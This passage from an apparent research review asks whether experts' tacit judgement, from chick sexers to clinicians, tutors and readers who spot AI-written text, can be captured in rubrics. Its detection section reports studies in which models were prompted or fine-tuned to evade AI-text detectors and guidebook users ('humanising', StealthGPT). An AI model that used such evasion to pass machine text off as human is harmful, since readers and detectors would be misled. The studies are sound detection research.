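Even a score of 89.8% would be too low for a hatchery. The sexers estimated that they needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy and between two and six years to reach their best, and they spent much of the later time learning very rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. At those rates, a sexer with 99% accuracy would earn 64 cents per hundred chicks, while someone with 89.8% accuracy would owe the hatchery about $2.67. The written rule covered the common cases, but the hatchery was paying largely for accuracy on the rest. A rubric for hollow text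 may also miss the rarer cases, and its value would then depend on how much those errors matter.

### Whether readers get the feedback they need

Kahneman, known for showing how intuition goes wrong, and Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works, expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain regular cues to the right answer, and people must have enough chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, unambiguous feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

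Chick sexers meet both conditions. The bead is a regular cue, and when two sexers disagreed about a bird, they cut it open on the spot to check its sex. Neonatal nurses get blood results and see how the baby fares. Kahneman and Klein contrast these cases with stock picking, where any publicly known cue would already have affected the price, so stock pickers can learn little from experience.

Feedback can also mislead. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He infected them himself by examining their tongues with unwashed hands, so his predictions came true.

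Some readers of hollow text get prompt, clear feedback. A teacher who suspects that a student is bluffing can ask a follow-up question and know within a minute, and a programmer can run the code that an explanation describes. But a journal reviewer who senses that a paper is empty usually recommends rejection and may never learn whether she was right. Collins discovered his mistake about underground noise only because he kept asking physicists about it. Readers often only check their judgments against each other's, and they may share the same mistakes.

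Rejecting a text can also remove the chance of learning from it. Some sexers called ambiguous chicks male, which Biederman and Shiffrar describe as a way to bury possible mistakes, presumably because hatcheries did not keep the males. An editor who rejects a sound but unusual paper similarly hides the mistake.

Specialists get plenty of feedback on their own subject. A doctor who treats ketoacidosis, for example, sees what happens to her patients' potassium. But recognising a bluff is a separate task from knowing the subject, and Kahneman and Klein think professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not others. They mention auditors, who can be expert with hard figures such as money owed by customers but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Fraud is probably the closer parallel to hollow text, since both can look sound when they aren't. A specialist's sense that a text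 is hollow therefore needs testing before anyone builds a rubric on it, even if she feels sure.

### The trouble with asking for reasons

Interviews may not reveal how experts make their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often cannot observe the causes of their own judgements and offer a plausible theory instead. In one demonstration, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked why, they cited the stockings' quality, not their position.

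Giving reasons may make the judgement worse. In a 1991 experiment by Wilson and Schooler, students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Some wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others answered unrelated questions. The students' ratings correlated with the trained tasters' ranking at 0.55 on average for those who gave no reasons and 0.11 for those who did. The usual explanation is that the students who gave reasons focused on ones that were easy to put into words, then adjusted their ratings to match.

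The Critical Decision Method avoids some of this. Klein and colleagues say that interviewers ask people what information they remember using, rather than why they reached a judgement. "The heel was still bleeding" reports an event that a chart or a colleague might confirm, whereas "I go by circulation" would be a theory. The interview also comes after the expert's judgement, so it can't spoil that judgement as the writing task apparently spoiled the students' ratings.

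This reply is good but incomplete. A nurse who knows that the baby turned out to have sepsis may remember the signs that fit and forget the ones that didn't. Klein and colleagues accept that memory distorts such accounts, so they treat the accounts as hypotheses. They also warn that turning a situation into a list of cues can oversimplify it. The chick study went further than the nursing interviews because Biederman and Shiffrar gave their hypothesis to novices and measured the result.

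The jam experiment may be a bigger problem for people who use rubrics than for those who write them. A rater who must score "clarity" and "depth" before giving an overall verdict is rather like the students who listed reasons first. However, the students had no training in tasting jam, and good criteria might direct raters to the right features, as the instruction sheet did for the novices. A researcher could test this by having some specialists give their verdict before seeing the criteria and others after.

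All this assumes that the cues remain reliable. Kahneman and Klein list several conditions for replacing human judgement with an algorithm, including that changing circumstances are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. The chick sexers' rule meets this condition because chick anatomy is stable. A rubric for hollow text may not, because a writer who learns that readers look for a mechanism can add a sentence that only sounds like one.

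## Clinicians and maths tutors: rules inferred from decisions

The interviews with nurses depended on what the nurses could remember and put into words. Researchers can instead collect many of an expert's decisions and look for a rule that reproduces them. The expert does her normal work and doesn't have to explain it. Psychologists first did this with simple statistics. More recently, researchers have tried it with a language model, which can read the experts' own words and write the rule in English.

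### Formulas that copied clinicians

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had used the results of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI, to rate 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The patients already had clear diagnoses of either psychosis or neurosis (an older term for conditions such as anxiety, in which patients do not lose touch with reality), so Goldberg could check the ratings.

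For each psychologist, he fitted a linear model, a formula that multiplies each of the questionnaire's 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the formulas' ratings at 0.31. Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on.

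Unlike Biederman and Shiffrar, Goldberg also tested his formulas on new cases. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, they still beat the psychologists on the other nine-tenths in 72% of comparisons. This is surprising because clinicians at the time believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, and a formula that only adds up the scores can't represent such patterns.

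The gain was small, and a formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. But Goldberg meant his method for situations in which nobody has the true answers, as is usually the case for researchers who study hollow text.

### Why the copies did better

Goldberg's explanation is that clinicians are inconsistent. They get bored, tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. A formula always gives the same profile the same rating, so it keeps the clinician's usual way of weighing the scores without the random variation.

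The lens model, named by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, makes this more precise. It treats the judge's ratings and the true answers as two things that both depend on the same cues, which here are the 11 scores. The lens model equation then splits the judge's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

| Term | What it measures | Average in Goldberg's study |
|---|---|---|
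| rₐ | Accuracy: the correlation between the judge's ratings and the true answers | 0.28 |
| Rₑ | How closely the best linear formula can match the true answers | 0.46 |
| Rₛ | How closely the best linear formula can match the judge's ratings | 0.77 |
| G | The correlation between the predictions of those two formulas | 0.68 |
| C | The correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained | 0.08 |

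Replacing the judge with her formula sets Rₛ to 1. The second half of the equation is then zero, and the formula's accuracy is G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. For the psychologists, the first half is about 0.24 and the second about 0.05. (The total is slightly above 0.28 because the equation is exact for each psychologist but only approximate for averages.) So the typical psychologist lost about 0.07 of accuracy by departing from her own formula and regained about 0.05 through something the formula missed, perhaps a real pattern among the scores.

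A formula inferred from a judge's decisions is more accurate than the judge only when she loses more accuracy by being inconsistent than she gains by noticing combinations of cues that the formula misses. Some specialists who read for hollow text might gain a good deal this way. For example, a technical term may be a good sign when an explanation follows it and a bad sign when none does, and no single weight for technical terms can express that.

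Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists gave an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula. A formula fitted to those averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because averaging had already cancelled most of the random variation. If several specialists can read every text, averaging their ratings may therefore be better than modelling one of them. The formula's main advantage is that it saves the specialists' time.

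Neither method removes a mistake that the judges share, such as overrating long answers.

### Whether the weights matter

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of whether the formulas had captured the clinicians' expertise. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan put the cues on a common scale and replaced the weights with random ones. They kept only the direction of each cue, so that a score suggesting psychosis still counted towards psychosis. They also tried weighting every cue equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the true answers in five studies.

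| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
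| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In another study he cites, doctors coded features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the coded features did. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, because the formula's weights were derived from the survival times.

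This is encouraging for rubric writers because, if their criteria are right, it may not matter much whether "explains the mechanism" carries three points or five. But the clinicians received 11 ready-made scores, whereas a specialist reading an answer about potassium has to notice what is worth scoring. Dawes thinks people have to do this part because a formula cannot. His argument also requires each cue to count in the same direction whatever the other cues are. A technical term breaks that condition, because whether it counts for or against an answer depends on whether an explanation comes with it.

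Later reviews found that formulas copied from judges were often more accurate than the judges, but the size of the advantage varied. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled results from 259 judgement tasks in 78 papers; the version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers. In the 2007 version, judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and the estimate for the formulas was 0.64. The advantage averaged 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Experts also had a much higher C (0.17 compared with 0.03), so they apparently knew more that a linear formula could not represent. However, only 27 of the tasks involved experts, and these differed from the others in ways besides expertise.

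In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) excluded studies in which judges received feedback. They found no clear evidence that expertise made a difference, but they did find that formulas helped more when the right answer was an objective fact, such as a bankruptcy, than when it was somebody's opinion or a test score. With hollow text, the right answer is usually another specialist's opinion, so this method may be little more accurate than the specialists.

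Karelaia and Hogarth also found no evidence that people learning such tasks improved their judgement when they were just told the right answer after each case. Information about how the cues were related to the answer did help. Most of these were short laboratory tasks, so the finding doesn't contradict the experience of chick sexers, who had months of feedback. But it suggests that a correct written rule can save novices some of that time.

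### Choosing between two texts

Goldberg's psychologists had to place every patient on a scale. According to *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), essay markers find it hard to use a scale consistently, even with a rubric. Standards vary between markers and can vary within a single marker. Comparative judgement avoids the scale by showing the expert two texts and asking only which is better. *Parameter estimation in Comparative Judgement* (2024) traces the method to the idea that people are better at comparing things than at judging them one at a time.

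To turn the choices into scores, researchers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each text a quality score and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) applies it to essays. If texts A and B have scores a and b, then:

chance that A beats B = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

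Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the chance is one half. A computer then finds the scores that make the experts' choices most likely.

Suppose specialists compare four answers to the potassium question, A to D, judging which has more substance. They compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, eight times each. A beats B six times, as B does C and D does C. Each winner is therefore ahead by three to one, which corresponds to a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set C's score to zero.

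| Answer | Wins | Share of comparisons won | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 8 | 75% | 2.20 |
| B | 8 of 16 | 50% | 1.10 |
| C | 4 of 16 | 25% | 0 |
| D | 6 of 8 | 75% | 1.10 |

A and D won equally often, but D faced only the weakest answer, so D scores no higher than B. The model also predicts results for pairs that nobody compared. A's lead of 2.20 over C means A should beat C about 90% of the time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) notes that counting wins often produces unstable rankings because it treats each comparison separately. It also warns that when language models compare texts, their choice can depend on which text comes first, so researchers need to correct for order.

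This kind of ranking doesn't show where hollow text begins. The scores would look the same whether all four answers were hollow or none were. To find that point, a researcher would have to include some answers that specialists had already classified as hollow or not. The experts also don't give reasons for their choices, so they don't have to invent any, but someone else has to work out what the better texts have in common. Researchers have since collected pairwise judgements of AI safety proposals, which raise the same problem.

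### A guide drawn from tutoring conversations

Goldberg's method needs someone to turn each case into numbers first. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the experts' actual replies and asked it to write the rule.

They used 700 real online tutoring conversations that Wang and colleagues had already collected from maths lessons for children aged roughly six to eleven. Each ended with a child's mistake and a novice tutor's reply, and Wang's team had asked expert teachers how they would have replied instead. In one conversation, Mike has four cookies and eats three, and the child says ten are left. The novice called this a good try and awarded a point for responding. The expert also praised the attempt, but then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing the three Mike ate. The novice's reply is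 hollow in the same way as the potassium answer about baselines, since it would suit any wrong answer to any question.

Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors and used their answers to write a three-step guide. Under the guide, a tutor infers the type of error, chooses a strategy and identifies the intention behind that strategy. Each step came with a list of options, such as "careless" for the type of error or "Provide a hint" for the strategy.

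Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, 320 of the conversations with both the novice and expert replies. They asked it to extract the expert teachers' thinking as a series of decisions. The resulting eight-step guide told tutors to identify the mistake, acknowledge the child's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding and end with encouragement.

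For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote two other guides, one without seeing any conversations and one that was based on the conversations but had to have three steps. In the first of two studies, GPT-4o used each guide to reply to mistakes in 122 conversations it had not seen. In the second, 456 people with no experience of maths tutoring each replied to five mistakes after reading one of the guides or none. GPT-4o scored the replies in both studies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and those in the first study also for how human they sounded.

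| Guide | GPT-4o's replies: average gain over no guide | Novices' replies: average points behind the experts |
|---|---|---|
| No guide | – | 0.843 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| By GPT-4o, without conversations | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, limited to three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| By GPT-4o, from conversations, no limit on steps | 0.716 | −0.088 |

The unrestricted guide from the conversations scored 0.246 points higher than the interview guide when GPT-4o used it. When people used it, it narrowed the gap between novices and experts by 0.517 points more than the interview guide did. Both differences were statistically significant. The conversations seem to have helped, because the guide that GPT-4o wrote without them did no better than the interview guide. Allowing more steps also seems to have helped, at least for novices, who gained no more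 from the three-step version than from the interview guide.

However, the interview guide was at some disadvantage because it lists 11 strategies and 11 intentions with no instructions on which to choose, whereas the eight-step guide sets out what the tutor should do. The result may therefore reflect how Wang's team wrote up the interviews as much as what the experts were able to explain.

### What improved

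The eight-step guide mainly made replies more caring. Compared with the interview guide, it raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.448 points for caring and 0.170 for usefulness, though the gain in usefulness fell just short of statistical significance. Among the novices, it raised scores for caring by 0.818 points but made no significant difference to usefulness.

Two of the eight steps are about encouragement, and one of them tells the tutor to begin with it. About 60% of the replies from novices who used this guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", compared with about 40% for the guide written without conversations. Encouragement is valuable to a child who has just made a mistake, but the novice in the cookie conversation had already said "good try" and gave no help with the subtraction. This guide had no clear advantage in getting novices to give that kind of help.

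Cho and colleagues also had GPT-4o use general tips for tutors from two university websites instead. The replies scored about as well overall as those from the eight-step guide and at least as well on caring, but they scored 0.404 and 0.603 points lower on usefulness. The interview guide came within 0.170 points of the eight-step guide on usefulness, so the interviews had probably captured much of what the experts knew about correcting mistakes in maths. The interview guide gave little prominence to kindness, which general tutoring tips could have supplied. Nobody tested the interview guide with a line about encouragement added.

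### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o wrote the guide, wrote the replies in the first study and scored the replies in both studies, so it may have favoured its own style. To check the scoring, Cho and colleagues asked eight experienced tutors to rate 40 replies, with six tutors rating each one. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the tutors' average was 0.71 overall and 0.79 for caring, but only 0.54 for usefulness, the quality that matters most here. The tutors' average ratings of usefulness were reliable, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the weaker match. Their ratings served only to check the scorer, so the comparison between guides still rests on scores from models.

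Other models gave broadly similar results. The main findings held when xAI's Grok 4 Fast rescored the replies from both studies. In a full rerun of the first study with two newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guide from the conversations again beat the interview guide. However, it was not significantly better than the guides these models wrote without conversations, so the experts' replies may have added little to what the models had already learned. With Claude 3 Haiku, a weaker model, the interview guide did better.

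GPT-4o's replies with the eight-step guide also scored 0.675 points higher than the experts' own. Consistency may explain part of this, as it did for Goldberg's formulas, since the experts' scores varied more between conversations. But GPT-4o scored about as high as the experts even without a guide. Either it was already as good as expert teachers at this task, or the three criteria missed much of what the experts did well.

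The second study also does not show that the novices had caught up with the experts. With the eight-step guide, their average gap of −0.088 was not significantly different from zero, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.784 to 0.607, so the experts could still have been ahead by more than half a point. The gap with the interview guide was not significantly different from zero either. The evidence for the eight-step guide is the direct comparison between the two guides, which covers five replies written immediately after a short lesson.

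Cho and colleagues tested how well people and models write replies, not how well they recognise hollow ones. To adapt the method, a researcher could give a model pairs of texts with specialists' choices between them, ask it for rules that explain the choices, and test whether new raters using the rules make the same choices as specialists on new texts. But the model might find rules that a bluffing writer can also follow. In the tutoring study, the instruction that apparently helped most was to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which a tutor can do without understanding the mistake.

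## Spotting AI-written articles: expert readers and their guidebook

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, a study of AI-written journalism, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected expert readers' advice on recognising AI text. They gave it to language models as a guide to detection, and also to a model generating text meant to escape detection. This came close to testing the guide against a writer trying to beat it, which nobody did with the tutoring guides.

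Their experts judged who had written an article, not whether it was hollow, so the researchers could check every answer.

### Three hundred articles

The 150 human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic, and could be understood without specialist knowledge. A language model received each article's title, subtitle, approximate length and publication name, and wrote its own version with quotations from experts. Readers saw the articles in random order, without titles, and did not know that they came in pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that led them to that label and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

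The articles came in five batches of 60, with half of each batch written by humans and half by AI. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third, GPT-4o wrote the AI articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the AI articles in the last two batches. In the fifth, the researchers instructed it to avoid the usual giveaways, a technique they call humanising.

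Five freelancers read the first batch of 60 articles. Four of them either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing, in one case every day. These four caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is little better than chance, yet their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text daily, got 58 of the 60 right.

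Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like the fifth by recruiting ten people who had a background in writing or editing and often used language models. They tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the first group. Five of the ten got at least four right, and four of those went on to label at least 54 of the 60 articles correctly. These four and the original high scorer became the study's experts.

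As a group, the experts caught 92.7% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones. Comparing these scores with the novices' overstates the experts' advantage, because the experts were selected for scoring high on that batch. The later batches are a fairer test. The paper's title attributes the skill to frequent users in general, but six of the ten recruits did not qualify as experts.

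### What the two groups looked for

The novices took any fancy or unusual word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write grammatically, so they attributed run-on sentences to AI, and they thought a neutral tone sounded artificial. But professional journalists often use unusual words and a neutral tone, which helps explain the false alarms. The novices were also wrong about grammar, since language models make fewer grammatical mistakes than people do.

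The experts knew which words models overuse, and they took an ungrammatical sentence as a sign of a human writer. The table shows some of the cues in their 1,500 explanations, which GPT-4o sorted into categories the researchers had defined.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What suggested an AI writer |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Patterns such as "not only … but also", and lists of exactly three items |
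| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing, without surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | People who all speak in the same formal voice as the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining and irrelevant details |
| Conclusions | 13.1% | A tidy, optimistic summary |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | Stock names such as "Emily Carter" |
| Factuality | 7.2% | Errors and invented facts |

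Each expert favoured certain clues. Only one noticed the recurring names, although 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural, and a third on how specific the details were.

Some of the experts' mistakes match the reasons they gave, which is some evidence that they didn't invent those reasons after the fact, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. Expert 2 relied on overused words more than the others did and had never used Claude. On the Claude batch, they caught 80% of the AI articles, the lowest share of the five experts, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Across all their explanations for false alarms, the experts mentioned vocabulary in 31%, typically because a human writer had used a word such as "delve".

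The experts seem to have been better at explaining themselves than the nurses were at first. Only 2.6% of their explanations included a clue that fit none of the categories, such as a remark that an article felt slightly artificial for no clear reason. But they had to write a paragraph of reasons every time, which may have pushed them to find some.

### Five readers and one vote

The experts' individual results varied more than their average on the first batch suggests. The table shows how many of the 30 AI articles in each batch each expert caught, with the number of human articles wrongly flagged, also out of 30, in brackets.

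| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) |
| Expert 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
| Expert 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Expert 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) |
| Majority vote | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) |

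Expert 3 had a perfect score on the Claude batch, then caught only five of o1-pro's 30 ordinary articles (16.7%) and none of its humanised ones. The expert's results on the first three batches gave no warning of this drop. Expert 3 had come to treat contractions, slang and words such as "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used many of them.

The majority vote made one mistake in 300 articles, so the experts were more reliable as a group than individually. A vote helps only when people make different mistakes. If the experts' misses on the last batch had been independent, the vote should have missed about one in 30 AI articles, but it missed none. Favouring different cues probably helped them, because an article that avoided one expert's cue could still contain another's.

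The vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%. The vote is also expensive, at about $14 per article for five judgements averaging $2.82 each.

### The guidebook

After the first four batches, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues they looked for, and compiled the lists into a guidebook. Its sections cover vocabulary, grammar, tone, introductions, conclusions and other features, and describe how human and AI writing differ in each. According to the guidebook, for example, AI-generated text always ends with a neat conclusion and avoids even mild swear words such as "darn".

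The guidebook lists more than 100 overused words and phrases, including "tapestry" and "delve" but also "life", "health", "change" and "such as". Almost any newspaper article contains a few of these. An expert presumably reacts to how many there are and how the writer uses them, but readers of the list have to judge both for themselves.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o and o1 to label the 300 articles, with and without the guidebook in the prompt.

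| | AI articles caught, of 150 | Human articles wrongly flagged, of 150 | Humanised articles caught, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 107 (71.3%) | 10 (6.7%) | 2 |
| GPT-4o with guidebook | 114 (76.0%) | 13 (8.7%) | 1 |
| o1 alone | 95 (63.3%) | 8 (5.3%) | 6 |
| o1 with guidebook | 70 (46.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| Experts' majority vote | 149 (99.3%) | 0 | 30 |

(The figures for o1 are totals of the five batches. The paper prints averages of 42.2% without the guidebook and 36.7% with it, which do not match its own batch results.)

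With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught seven more AI articles, a net gain that came entirely from o1-pro's ordinary articles, where it caught 24 instead of 17. It also wrongly flagged three more human-written articles. o1 became much more cautious with the guidebook and stopped flagging human-written articles, but it missed 25 more AI articles. Neither model performed nearly as well as the experts who supplied the guidebook's advice.

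The guidebook made a bigger difference when GPT-4o had to describe an article's features before giving its verdict. Without the guidebook, this step cut its detection rate from 71.3% to 42.0%. With the guidebook, the rate was 78.0%, although false alarms rose from 2.0% to 10.0%. The drop resembles that of the students who judged jam less well after writing down their reasons, and the higher rate with the guidebook suggests that good criteria can prevent some of the damage. The comparison is loose because a language model's written analysis may not work like a student's.

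None of these scores comes from a fair test of the guidebook. The experts wrote their lists after reading the first four batches, so their advice drew on the same articles that the models then labelled. Biederman and Shiffrar similarly tested their instruction sheet on the pictures they had derived it from. The fifth batch was new, but o1-pro's prompt for writing it included the guidebook, sample articles and an instruction to fool anyone using the guidebook. New articles by a writer who had never seen the guidebook would have made a fairer test.

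Four of the five experts still caught at least 26 of the 30 humanised articles in the fifth batch, though with less confidence than before. They noticed signs that the written advice had left out. The articles now named real people instead of using names like Emily and Sarah, but gave them titles such as "Dr." far more often than journalists do. One expert objected to wheat that "stores" a lineage and genes that are "honed". Neither verb is on the list of overused words, but the expert could tell that a journalist would be unlikely to use them that way.

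Russell and colleagues gave the guidebook only to models. No one has tested whether it would help novices, as the one-page sheet helped novices tell male chicks from female ones.

### A classifier that never saw the reasons

Pangram, a commercial detector, did almost as well as the experts' vote without using any of their advice. Its developers trained it on human and AI texts and repeatedly retrained it on difficult examples. On the 300 articles, the standard version caught 147 of the 150 AI articles and wrongly flagged three human ones. A version with extra training on humanised text caught 149, the same number as the experts' vote, and wrongly flagged four. Other detectors did worse on the humanised batch. GPTZero, also commercial, caught 46.7% of it, and the open-source Binoculars caught 6.7%.

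So a program can learn the skill even when the written guide fails, at least for this task. But Pangram learned from texts whose origin was already known, not from the experts' judgement. A developer can generate any number of correctly labelled AI texts with a model. Hollow text, however, has to be labelled by specialists, so a classifier would also learn their mistakes.

Pangram also did well on other kinds of text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, from novels to restaurant reviews, and on matching passages by four newer models. A detector gives each text a score, and the user chooses the cut-off above which a text counts as AI. With the cut-off at 0.5, Pangram wrongly flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero wrongly flagged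 0.7% and missed up to 2.9%. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged only 0.1% but missed up to 37%.

The fourth detector, an open-source program trained on output from the 2019 language model GPT-2, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same cut-off. Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanising tool. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. Jabarian and Imas expect such results to change as models, detectors and humanising tools develop, and they recommend regular audits.

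### Detection of newer models

Tests in 2026 show that Pangram still very rarely mislabels human writing as AI-generated. It flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) and two of 20,100 web pages from a control period in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

Pangram detects some kinds of AI text better than others. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), both Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts that GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from a few opening words. But Pangram caught only about 71% of the non-English AI texts in the web study. In the study of abstracts, where models had rewritten human originals, it missed between 26.5% and 45.2%, depending on the scientific field, and its results also varied greatly with the version of the model.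 *SnapJudge* (2026) tested Pangram 4 on the plain text alone of mathematical proofs and narrative prose, including stories, by leading models. With the cut-off set to allow one false alarm per thousand human texts, Pangram 4 caught 65.6% of the proofs and 87.1% of the prose. Proofs follow strict conventions, which may leave a writer less room for a recognisable style.

A developer can also train the giveaways out of a model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025), Pangram flagged 97% of texts by models that were only prompted as AI-written, but 3% of texts by fine-tuned models.

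General-purpose models have caught up with the specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave 72 models the same plain prompt, with no guidebook, and asked who had written each text (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, 2026). The team included Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, and a researcher from Pangram's developer. On a sample of 860 documents, average accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Without the AI-edited human writing, which Pangram defines differently, Fable 5.2 averaged 98.8% and Pangram 4.1 averaged 97.5%.

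The newer models evidently no longer need experts to tell them what AI writing looks like. They also explain their verdicts, citing cues that agree with earlier research, but their explanations warrant the same caution as people's. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models were common. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, no more than four of its verdicts on the prose changed, about as many as when they reran the same prompt. The date therefore had little influence on the verdict in most of these documents.

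### Teaching novices to tell

Most readers are not as good as experts at spotting AI-written text. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants recognised 67.3% of human posts but only 43.0% of AI-altered ones. They labelled the altered posts human about as often as AI, and sometimes said they didn't know. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to spot overall.

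Short training courses have achieved little. According to a summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people trained to recognise the output of GPT-3, a 2020 model, reached only about 55% accuracy. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes in more detail a training experiment that compared written instructions about cues, labelled examples with explanations, and pairs of texts with explanations. All three improved people's scores, but only the labelled examples had a statistically significant effect, as one would expect from Polanyi's argument that definitions rely on examples.

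The same paper reports a different approach, in which Czech readers received no advice but one group learned after each text whether they had been right. That group became significantly more accurate and better at knowing when they were likely to be wrong. Readers without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident. Like Russell's novices, the Czech readers started with false ideas about AI writing, in particular that it would be stiff and hard to read. Penn Engineering also reports that a large University of Pennsylvania study found people could learn to tell machine text from human text.

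Feedback may also explain how Russell's experts gained their skill. The researchers never told them which articles they had got wrong. But someone who prompts ChatGPT and edits the result knows that ChatGPT wrote the draft, so every draft is a labelled example of AI writing. This meets Kahneman and Klein's condition of prompt and unambiguous feedback, as long as the models' writing patterns stay the same. The person who used a chatbot, but not for writing, had less reason to study its prose.

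The skill also takes sustained attention. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) could not reliably tell AI-written news from news written by people. Their accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items, then fell after about 30, as they called more and more items fake. Russell's experts had a week for each batch of 60 and could stop whenever they liked.

### Authorship and substance

Knowing a subject does not seem to help much in recognising AI text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which eight spine surgeons could not tell whether a human or an AI had written personal statements from applicants in their field. In another, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Experienced running coaches often could not identify AI-written training plans either. Even so, these are the experts one would ask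 whether such texts had any substance, and they might well have been able to judge that.

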